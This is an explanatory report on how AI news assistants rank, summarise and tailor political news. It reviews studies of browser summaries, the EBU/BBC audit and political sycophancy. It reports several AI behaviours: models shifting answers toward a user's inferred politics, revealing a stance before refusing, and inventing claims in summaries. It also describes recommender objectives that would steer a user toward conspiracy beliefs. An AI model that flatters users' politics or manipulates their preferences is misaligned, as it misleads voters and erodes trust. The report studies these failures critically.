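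This drawback might be smaller with more tweets to choose from. An engagement algorithm had picked about half of this small pool, so polite tweets from the other party may have been scarce. Many tweets also had the same rating, and Milli and colleagues at first broke these ties at random. When they instead favored tweets that were less hostile toward the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side.

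Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found no loss of cross-party exposure, but their participants had a different task. In a survey, Americans aged 18 to 24 each scrolled through a mock feed of eight posts for one minute and reacted as usual. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what an ideal feed would contain. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but engaged with both about equally.

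Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 of these people, who had all engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed but then gave it one coin at most. They excluded four people without this gap, so we can't use the interviews to estimate how common the gap is, but the interviews do show what people choose when they have time to think. Each participant picked an invented user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built a feed for that user from fifteen posts. The feeds put reliable sources near the top and mixed left and right about as much as a feed ranked by engagement, and one participant deliberately put Fox News next to CNN.

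The contrast with Twitter may arise because the fifteen posts covered both sides by design and the participants were choosing for somebody else. People may be more willing to recommend both sides to a stranger than to read both sides themselves. However, two participants who wanted a trustworthy feed didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up with something close to the engagement ranking.

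The best evidence on what people do with a labeled choice comes from TailorMadeTimes, a news app that Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built for *News Customization with AI* (2025). The app used AI to rewrite Associated Press stories. Users moved sliders to make the writing more entertaining, more positive, more negative or simpler. One group could also choose a liberal or a conservative version, and another could choose "Facts Only," which removed opinion. The sliders changed the wording but not which stories appeared. A control group had no sliders, and each member got a single unlabeled version throughout.

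Chopra and colleagues paid participants to use the app for ten days, and participants could then continue for another ten without pay. During the paid period, users who could choose a political slant spent 37% of their time on the regular version, which was the default. Democrats in this group spent 24% of their time on the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% of theirs on the conservative one. Users who were instead offered a Facts Only version spent 46% of their time on it and 18% on the default.

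The control group's behavior shows why clicks are a poor measure of wishes. After the payments stopped, people without sliders spent about the same amount of time on the app whether they had the negative version or any other. People with sliders spent almost no time on negative versions and were more satisfied with their news. The participants had all expressed interest in an AI news app, so they may have been unusually willing to adjust one.

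Customization had no detectable effect on factual knowledge or political polarization. Chopra and colleagues don't find this surprising, since everyone received the same stories. The experiment therefore supports letting the voter choose the tone of her digest. It didn't test what happens when her wishes also decide whether she hears about the audit.

### Six stories and a weight

The assistant needs a rule for cases where the voter's wishes favor one story and her knowledge would gain more from another. A simple rule is

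score = w·p + (1 − w)·e

where p is how well the story matches her stated wishes, e is how much knowledge she can expect to gain from it, and w is the weight on her wishes. All three run from 0 to 1. If w is 1, only her wishes count, and if w is 0, only knowledge does.

Suppose the digest has room for three of the six invented stories below. The voter's candidate is on the left, and story D is the state auditor's report on his housing record.

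| Story | Match to wishes (p) | Gain in knowledge (e) | Side | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Left | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | Left | 0.55 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | Neutral | 0.65 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.9 | Right | 0.65 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.7 | Neutral | 0.50 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.3 | Right | 0.25 |

Ranking by wishes alone gives her A, B and C, so she gets two stories from her own side and misses the audit. Ranking by knowledge alone gives her C, D and E, which include the audit but neither of the stories she wanted most. With equal weights, C and D tie for first and B comes third. A balance rule that takes the best match from each of the three groups gives A, C and D.

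The digest changes at only two values of w. Below about 0.44, it contains C, D and E. Between about 0.44 and 0.62, it contains B, C and D, and above about 0.62, it contains A, B and C. A company that raised w from 0.60 to 0.65 would remove the audit (D) from the voter's digest, and she would have no way of noticing.

No value of w produces the balanced digest of A, C and D, which requires both A and D to score higher than B. A scores higher than B only when w is above about 0.67, and D does only when w is below 0.60. An assistant that is supposed to keep a political balance therefore needs a separate rule in addition to its scores, such as reserving one place for each side.

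### Where the numbers come from

The inputs are less certain than the table makes them look. To get p, an assistant could have a language model compare each story with the voter's instructions and the rest of her profile. The estimate goes wrong if the profile is out of date or the model takes an instruction too literally. If the model applied "nothing from the other party" to the auditor and cut the audit's p from 0.4 to 0, the audit's score with equal weights would fall to 0.45, and the story would drop out of the digest. The assistant could also estimate p from her clicks, but then it would be serving her revealed preferences while claiming to follow her wishes.

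The gain in knowledge is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what she will learn from a story before she reads it. An assistant could combine ratings of the source, a model's judgment of how much the story bears on her vote, and a record of what she has already read. Source ratings are crude, because a highly rated outlet also publishes trivial articles and a poorly rated one may be the only one covering a county meeting. Kim and colleagues counted an outlet as trustworthy if NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave it at least 60 points out of 100.

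The model's judgments can also be wrong, and small errors can change the ranking. If the true e for the audit were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the audit would tie with A and E for the last place. The formula also scores each story as if the voter would read nothing else. If C is a newspaper article about the same audit, she will learn little from it after reading D, but C and D would still take the top places. A company could check its estimates by quizzing users later, though it would have to decide which facts to include.

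Side labels often come from organizations that rate the political lean of outlets, such as AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check. Readers or language models can also label individual items. Milli and colleagues tried both with tweets and got broadly similar results. The right label isn't always obvious, though. The auditor belongs to the party on the right, but his report is a count of houses, which many people would call neutral. If the assistant relabels it as neutral, F becomes the only story labeled right, and the balance rule selects A, C and F. The audit is then replaced by the story that has the lowest score when the weights are equal.

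### From a sentence to a ranking

The voter won't type in values of p. She might write, "Tell me if my candidate is making things up, but spare me the speeches." Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, developed a method for turning such a request into scores for a very large catalog. It works as follows:

1. Before anyone uses the system, a language model writes sample requests, and another model judges how well particular items fit them. Carroll and colleagues generated 220,000 of these judgments about films.
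2. The researchers train two models to reproduce the judgments. One turns a user's request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for each item. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives an estimate of how well the item fits the request.
3. The system calculates the items' embeddings in advance. When a request arrives, it has to calculate only one new embedding and compare it with the stored ones.
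4. The system multiplies the estimated fit by a weight and adds it to the item's usual score, which mostly predicts engagement such as likes and comments.

In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues changed the last step by ranking the films separately by engagement and by fit, then combining the ranks. Adding the raw scores had worked less well, and they suspect this was because the two kinds of score had very different distributions. The same problem could affect p and e, because 0.7 may not mean the same on both scales. In the six-story example, combining ranks with equal weights still gives B, C and D.

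The method is fast enough to affect which items the system retrieves. This matters because re-ordering a shortlist can't add a report that the shortlist lacks. If the system only had to rank forty articles, a language model could read and score each one.

Carroll and colleagues tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a website for rating films. These users felt more in control and more satisfied than with the usual filters, and they did not engage less with the recommendations. These results may not hold for news, where requests are harder to interpret and the available articles change hourly. A ranking also fills all its places, even when too few items match the request. For example, a request for films with a green ogre produced two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

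CTRL-Rec balances stated preferences against revealed ones and has no separate term for knowledge, so a user who wants to be better informed has to ask for that. One of the paper's sample requests is for respectful posts from a perspective different from the user's.

### Letting users adjust their political profile

Another way to give the voter control is to show her the profile and let her change it. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this in late 2021 with 102 Americans who had voted in 2020. Participants first gave their views on eleven topics, from abortion to welfare, and then voted thirty articles up or down. The system ranked articles by a weighted sum, with 40% of the weight on whether the user would probably vote the article up and 60% on how well it fit the user's interests and political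 views.

Half of the participants had only the voting buttons. The rest could also see the average political lean of their top 200 articles on each topic, and move sliders to change the lean or the amount of coverage. On a scale from 0 to 2, recommendations became less extreme by 0.20 points for people with sliders and 0.08 points for people without them.

The average combines movements in opposite directions. Among people with sliders, those whose recommendations were fairly or very extreme at the start moved about 0.4 points toward the center, while those who started with the least extreme recommendations moved slightly outward. The evidence is modest because none of the differences between the two groups, with and without sliders, meets the stricter threshold that Liu and colleagues report to account for multiple tests.

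On a scale from 0 to 1, political diversity fell by 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without them, so the sliders don't explain the overall decline. A feed can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time. If it contains only centrist articles, it scores zero on both measures. An equal mix of far-left and far-right articles is as extreme as possible, but more diverse than the centrist feed. A profile page that shows the voter only an average could therefore mislead her, and she would need to see the spread as well.

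People with sliders agreed more strongly that they had learned how news recommendation works. However, the clearest sign of people noticing their own filter bubbles came from the group without sliders. Its members first said they had seen diverse articles, but far fewer said so after Liu and colleagues showed them a chart of the articles' political leanings. People with sliders reported enjoying the system less, perhaps because it took more effort or because they had steered themselves toward articles they disliked.

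### Preferences that the digest changes

The voter's preferences, so far assumed to be hard to measure but stable, may change because of what the assistant shows her. After six months of digests full of stories like A and B, she may care more about those subjects and have less patience for audits. If the assistant then updates her profile, p will rise for such stories, and the digest will appear to suit her better than before.

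Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard approach, a fixed reward function scores each action an AI system takes, and the system tries to maximize the total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The person's earlier self can then judge an action good while their later self judges it bad, and somebody has to decide whose evaluation counts.

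Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. He rates the first exposure at −100. It changes his mind, so he rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing counts as zero, the total returns to zero after two exposures and is positive from the third. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at each step, over three or more steps, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time come close to having this objective.

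Judging everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this outcome, but if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep feeding them to him and steer him back to them if he began to have doubts. In the voter's case, an instruction she wrote during a week of attack ads would govern her digest long after she had changed her mind. Judging by her final preferences is riskier still, because the assistant would get full credit for any change that left her pleased.

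Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change a person's views slowly, but it has a strong incentive to use clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows a course of action only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

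They remain cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of how to do it. An assistant could keep the voter's older instructions, show her how her profile has changed, and ask which changes she endorses. Giving some weight to her knowledge of the facts would also help, because no digest can change how many homes her candidate built. But asking her again every year isn't a complete safeguard. If the digest has already changed what she wants, she may sincerely ask for more of the same, and the assistant will record her answer as a stated preference.

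## What summaries do to political news

Once the audit has made it into the voter's digest, the assistant still has to cut the article to a sentence or two. It can mislead her at this step without writing anything false. Suppose the newspaper reported the following:

> The state auditor said on Tuesday that he could confirm only 1,500 of the 4,000 homes the candidate takes credit for. The candidate called the audit a political stunt and said it left out 2,000 homes under construction. The auditor replied that nobody can live in an unfinished home.

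Each of these summaries is true:

- "The auditor could confirm only 1,500 of the candidate's 4,000 homes." This omits the candidate's reply.
- "The candidate says 2,000 homes are under construction, after an audit questioned his record." This emphasizes the reply and drops the auditor's number.
- "A politician from the other party has disputed the candidate's housing record." The attribution is correct, but it makes an official count sound like a campaign attack.
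- "The auditor and the candidate differ over how to count new homes." The tone is so mild that the voter would never guess how far apart the two men are.

Real assistants produce similar distortions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, describes many cases. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The researchers behind the figure had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29. They found an effect in 25 of those 29, or 86%, while ChatGPT's wording implied 11%. Microsoft's Copilot cited an article about a radio debate but reported only one of the two opposing views.

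Distortions can also favor one side consistently. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) swapped Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles and found consistent differences between the summaries, such as less emphasis on Trump. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) used 20,344 articles on five divisive issues and found that several well-known language models leaned toward the Democrats, most strongly on gun control. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier.

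### The browser audit

Xia and colleagues tested the built-in summary functions of three current browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets, five on the left, five in the center and five on the right. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in all three browsers and used the summary function. All three returned a usable summary for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries. Every summary came from a fresh conversation, so the audit can't show how a browser might adapt to a returning user. It also leaves out Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages.

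To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, check each sentence of every summary against the article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the model could not verify the other 14.7%. Its labels matched human ones for 94% of 880 test sentences. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83.4% and Chrome with 76.6%. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

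Xia and colleagues also examined 90 summaries by hand and found 163 sentences that the source articles contradicted or didn't confirm. Attribution errors were the most common problem, appearing in 51 sentences. One summary attributed details of planned immigration raids to "rights advocates and local officials" when they had come from a single advocate. Other sentences exaggerated, such as one that said Trump had made no attempts to reconcile with his primary rival Nikki Haley when the article said he had made few. Some of the unconfirmed sentences were harmless because they added correct background or used other text on the page.

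Nine of the 880 sentences were entirely made up. Each appeared in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained a made-up claim. If that rate held generally, a voter who read ten summaries every morning would see about one made-up claim a day.

The accuracy score can't detect omissions because it checks only the sentences in the summary. The one-line summary that leaves out the candidate's reply would score 100%.

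### Less slant, but not equally for both parties

Xia and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 and a separate classifier to rate the slant and emotion of every article and summary. All five measures fell from article to summary more often than they rose.

| Measure | Summary reduced it, where the article had it | Summary introduced it, where the article did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias | 30.8% | 2.6% |
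| Stance for or against a party | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

About two-thirds of the slanted articles kept their slant when summarized. The least favorable result was for fear, and the researchers' examples show how shortening a text can make it more alarming. One article began by saying that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started, but the summaries put the outbreak first. Other summaries kept a criticism or a threat but dropped the hedges and context around it.

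The browsers treated the two parties differently. They gave more neutral summaries to 41.2% of the articles that favored Republicans, but to only 22.6% of those that were hostile to Republicans. For Democrats, the two rates were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. The Republican gap appeared in all three browsers and was widest in Edge (53% against 24%), followed by Chrome (40% against 24%) and Comet (31% against 20%).

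After reading 20 of the articles and their summaries, Xia and colleagues suggested that much of this gap comes from the articles themselves. Writers often express support through positive framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily even out. Hostile articles tend to consist of specific criticism, and a summary without it would have little content left. This alone would produce a similar gap for Democrats, but criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that praised Republicans, and a summary can drop a side theme. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 20 articles.

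That explanation doesn't account for Edge, which neutralized 53% of pro-Republican articles but only 37% of pro-Democratic ones. In Chrome and Comet, the two rates were within two percentage points of each other. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary," but it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may soften pro-Republican content more.

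By their counts, original articles hostile to Republicans outnumbered favorable ones by five to one. The ratio rose to about seven to one in Edge's summaries and stayed near five to one in Chrome's and Comet's. For Democrats, the ratio fell in all three browsers, from 2.8 to one to between 2.3 and 2.6 to one. Someone who read only Edge's summaries would therefore see coverage that was calmer than the original articles but more lopsided against Republicans.

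### Why answers to news questions look worse

The EBU and BBC study found much worse results. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

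Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The test itself may have contributed, because the journalists asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, and Gemini often claimed to do so without linking to any. The raters also worked for organizations whose reporting the assistants were using, and those organizations want regulators to act.

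The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the same study, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

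Newer chatbots did well on a narrower test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, generated from BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. Most of the stories were less than a day old. The chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly on average, and the best one, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, partly because the chatbots tended to find English pages that gave different details. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

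The three headline figures measure different things.

| Study | Task | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Summarize an open article | Sentences that the article supports | 82.8% |
| EBU and BBC | Answer a news question | Answers with a significant issue | 45% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Answer a factual question about recent news | Correct multiple-choice answers | 88.1% |

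A browser that summarizes an open page avoids the hardest part of answering a news question, which is finding the right source. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, over 70% of errors arose because the chatbot found nothing relevant or used a different source with different details. It found the right source but misread it in only 49 of 12,600 answers. A summary leaves more room for misreading, though, because it has to convey a whole article rather than a single detail.

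Scoring explains much of the remaining difference. Summaries in the audit's hand-checked sample had about ten sentences each, so one bad sentence barely lowers a summary's score, while a single significant issue was enough to count against an answer in the EBU and BBC study. Only 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's had no unsupported sentences, so on average roughly three-quarters had at least one. That is close to the 81% of answers in which the journalists found at least a minor issue, although the two studies used different standards for a flaw.

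The journalists also penalized missing context and poor sourcing, which neither of the other headline figures covers. Some of their questions had no settled factual answer, such as whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. They tested products from mid-2025, some of which ran on models that are now old.

A political digest involves both summarizing and searching. The browser audit is the better guide to the assistant's errors when it shortens an article it already has. When the voter asks about the sheriff's race, the assistant has to search, and Suzgun and colleagues found that failed searches were concentrated on local details and specific names.

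A user's question may also contain a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered a fact in some of their questions, for example by crediting the conservative Heritage Foundation with a figure about Project 2025 that came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Across the four chatbots they tested this way, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The researchers designed these questions to deceive, so ordinary mistakes may do less damage. But a voter who half remembers an attack ad could easily ask something similar, and the answer might confirm the ad's claim.

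### Whether calmer news serves the reader

Toning down partisan news could be good for voters. Xia and colleagues cite research that links partisan news to polarization and hostility toward the other party, and negative news to lower well-being and avoidance of politics. The popularity of the "Facts Only" version in the TailorMadeTimes experiment showed that some readers also prefer a plain style. However, the browser audit measured the texts, not their effects on readers, so we don't know whether these summaries make anyone less hostile.

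Strong language can also be informative. If a candidate calls election officials traitors and a voter reads in her digest that he "criticized" them, she misses information that might have changed her vote. An outlet's own adjectives are less informative about events, but they show the outlet's views. Without them, she could mistake a mild summary of a furious editorial for ordinary reporting.

The audit did not separately measure how much of the reporters' own language and how much quoted language the browsers removed. For ideological bias, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to judge the author's own framing and ignore views the author merely quoted. For anger, they asked only how much the report expressed. The 56% of angry articles that became calmer could therefore have lost a reporter's indignation, a politician's, or both. Voters need to know about a politician's indignation, even if many would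 be glad to be spared a reporter's.

An assistant could respect this difference by dropping the reporter's adjectives and quoting the politician's strongest words. It would have to quote them exactly, which assistants in 2025 often failed to do. The EBU and BBC found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the answers that contained them. Perplexity, for example, changed a British union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. A company could catch such changes with a simple program that checks whether each quoted phrase appears in the source.

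A summary can also keep an article's framing deliberately. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) presents a summarization method that preserves more of an article's moral framing without lowering the overall quality of the summary. This suits a reader who wants to know what a columnist argued, but it is less suitable for someone who only wants to know what happened, because it also passes on the slant.

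The assistant could also tell the voter that it has changed the tone. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosing the use of AI modestly improved readers' trust in altered news, though companies might fear the opposite. A label such as "opinion, strongly critical of the governor" would add six words to the digest and let her know the original's tone.

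## How answers change with the user's politics

The browser audit started every summary in a fresh conversation, so the browsers had no information about the reader. The voter's assistant has months of information about her. Suppose she and a neighbor who supports the other candidate for governor each ask their assistant whether the auditor's report is fair. Her assistant describes a dispute over how to count homes, while his describes a damning finding. This is accommodation, in which an assistant shifts its answers toward the political views it attributes to the user. AI researchers treat it as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

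### Where accommodation comes from

To accommodate a user's politics, an assistant first has to infer them, which it can do even if the user never names a party. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users give their views on a single issue, such as abortion or climate change, and then ask the assistant to place them on a scale from conservative (0) to liberal (10). All six systems put the users in the right order.

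The tendency to agree comes largely from training, which Timoneda divides into three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing.
2. It learns to respond to instructions from examples that pair a prompt with a good response.
3. The developer has the model write several answers to each prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developer then adjusts the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

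The third stage rewards agreement because raters tend to prefer answers that fit what the user has already said. The model learns to give such answers in general, although nobody has told it to flatter anyone. Timoneda cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Beyond some point, training a model to please its raters makes its answers worse by the standard the ratings were meant to measure.

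A user's political identity and stated opinion can affect a model's answers separately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on short invented news items about US policy. The prompts included a description of the user as one of nine types of American voter, an opinion from the user, both, or neither. Some models changed their answers more in response to the opinion, and others more in response to the description. When a prompt included both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. An assistant trained not to echo users' opinions could therefore still stereotype them by party. Giving a model a political character of its own changed its starting position but did little to reduce its response to the user.

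### A sentence about the user, or a stored opinion

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measured how much models' answers to survey questions change when the asker states their politics in one opening sentence. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, some to the questions alone and some to questions in which the asker first identified as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers without an opening sentence were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time, depending on the model. That range fell to 14–43% with a conservative asker and rose to 85–93% with a progressive one.

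On the researchers' main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. This is partly because a model whose answers already favor the Democratic side on three questions in four has little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that the models respond to an unidentified asker as if that person wanted a Democratic answer. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' choice 75% of the time for an unidentified asker, 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. When asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses.

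If this is right, some of the left-wing lean that researchers find in chatbots comes from the chatbots adjusting their answers to suit researchers. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model's account of what the asker wants may not explain its answer. A model could also treat the opening line as a request to answer as a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, which they would not expect if the models were only following instructions. But there were only six models, and the starting position is part of both measurements, which tends to produce such a correlation anyway.

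A user's stored political opinions can affect an assistant's answers on other subjects in later conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used ChatGPT's custom instructions or memory to give it a user's conservative or liberal views on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects in new chats. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended finishing border barriers to the user with conservative instructions and automatic voter registration to the user with liberal ones. When asked how to improve the world, it again suggested border security to the conservative user.

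The news stories ChatGPT picked showed no relation to the user's politics, which is the most relevant result for a news digest. Both findings are tentative, because the researchers asked most questions only once per version and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The conservative user's two sets of answers, one based on instructions and the other on memory, shared no more vocabulary with each other than with the liberal user's answers, so the case for accommodation in this study rests on the researchers' reading of the content.

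### Six assistants and 7,500 conversations

Most such studies record how far an answer moves. Timoneda argues that they should also record who gets an answer at all, and proposes the term "speech regime" for a system's policy on political speech. Given the user and the topic, the regime determines whether the system answers, what it says, and what it conveys when it declines. In symbols, it is

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

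where e is engagement (whether the system takes a position), s is its stance, and τ is transmission, which covers whatever a reply conveys without an explicit position, such as the wording of a refusal. The user's inferred politics are u, and t is the topic. A newspaper's editorial policy is the special case in which u makes no difference.

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems in 2026 to estimate these regimes, randomly assigning each scripted user a political identity, such as strongly conservative, undecided or moderately liberal. The user revealed this identity over seven messages of small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Other users asked the question without revealing their politics. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, whether Nazism was evil, and whether pineapple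 belongs on pizza.

Two AI judges scored the answers, counting an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing a view. The refusal rates below therefore include answers that many people would call helpful. The systems differed widely on abortion.

| System | Answers that refused | Average positions across user groups (0 = always illegal, 10 = always legal) | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
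| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 | Engager: answers most users and moves with them |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | Abstainer: takes no position with anyone |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers for most groups | Selective abstainer: answers mainly one group |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 | Conditional engager: answers rarely, but moves with the user |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 | Conditional engager |
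| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 | Conditional engager |

GPT's answers to strong liberals supported legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives proposed a compromise. Gemma, an open model from Google, took no position in any of its 900 answers. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everybody else. Some of those conservatives got a liberal answer and others a conservative one, so the user's politics mainly affected how often Claude took a position. Grok's answers to strong conservatives matched their views almost exactly, while its answers to strong liberals were slightly on the restrictive side of the middle.

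When a system refused most questions, its average is based on few answers. Timoneda checked how the results would change if every refused answer had gone against the pattern as strongly as possible. On abortion, only GPT's accommodation remained under this extreme assumption.

A system can also reveal its view before it refuses to give one. DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but they had already taken sides in their earlier replies to the users' remarks, so a voter who read only the final refusal would think the system was neutral. DeepSeek's last reply before the question averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

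How the systems responded to users' politics also varied by topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused nearly everyone at similar rates and DeepSeek answered most users. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost the same answer to people who called it a hoax as to people who accepted the science. Gemma declined to take a position in almost half of its answers to skeptics. Grok agreed outright with skeptics in about a quarter of its answers to them, but stated the scientific consensus to users who had revealed nothing about their views. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly.

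The pizza question was a control, since agreeing with users about pineapple carries little risk for a company. All six systems adjusted their answers to the user's taste. Claude's answers averaged 4.5 out of 10 for people who disliked pineapple and 8.2 for those who loved it. This shows that a system that holds back on abortion can adapt to users. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy, though an outsider can't tell which parts of it a company chose and which emerged from training.

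After the abortion questions, the users asked about gun control, which they had not mentioned before. Only Grok's answers on gun control followed the views they had expressed on abortion. With this kind of spillover, a voter who told her assistant what she thinks about abortion could get slanted news about guns in her digest without having said anything on the subject.

Timoneda also ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed it twice, and then it answered mostly liberals. It accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 answered sooner and still accommodated conservatives, but its answers to strong liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 at the three stages of questioning. If refusals count as 5, the overall average was 5.10 for Grok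 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so comparing only these averages would have shown little change. The change fits the stated political aims of xAI, Grok's developer, but whether the company intended it can't be determined from the data.

### What scripted users can't show

Each scripted user sent the same lines in all fifty conversations, whatever the assistant replied. The repetitions show how much a system's answers vary with one user, but not how it would respond to another conservative who used different words. The scripts may also differ in more than politics. The strongly conservative user called abortion murder and wanted a ban with no exceptions, and Claude always raised exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy in its last reply before the question. Claude may have answered this user more often because the demand was absolute, and a conservative who wanted a ban with exceptions might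 have received the usual refusal.

Few real users state their position in four messages and then ask for a one-line verdict. Zu found that most political conversations with AI are requests for information or help with a text. Timoneda also accessed the commercial systems through their developer interfaces, without the memory that a consumer app builds up over months. Because the users were scripted, the study couldn't measure whether the answers change people's beliefs. It shows that the systems treat users differently under controlled conditions, but not how often this happens to real voters.

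Knowing more about a user can make an assistant more or less agreeable, depending on what the user asks it to do. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of users' age, work, education and personality, but not their politics. An AI judge compared each personalized answer with a generic one, so 50% would mean no difference. When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answers were warmer, but the judge found them more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons. In debates, it found the personalized answers more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons.

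Kelley and Riedl think that knowledge about a person strengthens whatever role the model is playing. A model acting as an adviser can use it to find the flaw in someone's account, while one acting as a debating partner uses it to get along with them. In ten-round debates, which they tested on one model, the model gave up its position more often when arguments drew on the user's supposed personal experience, but not when it was given a description of the user. If the same holds for politics, the voter might get a more independent answer by asking what she should know about the audit than by arguing that it is unfair and telling the assistant about her sister's new home.

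### What developers promise and what they test

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, as a formal framework. According to Timoneda, the version in force during the study covers politics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits." OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says ChatGPT should be objective by default and help people explore several perspectives. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* notes that most of the rules are defaults that users can change. An earlier version warned that refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*.

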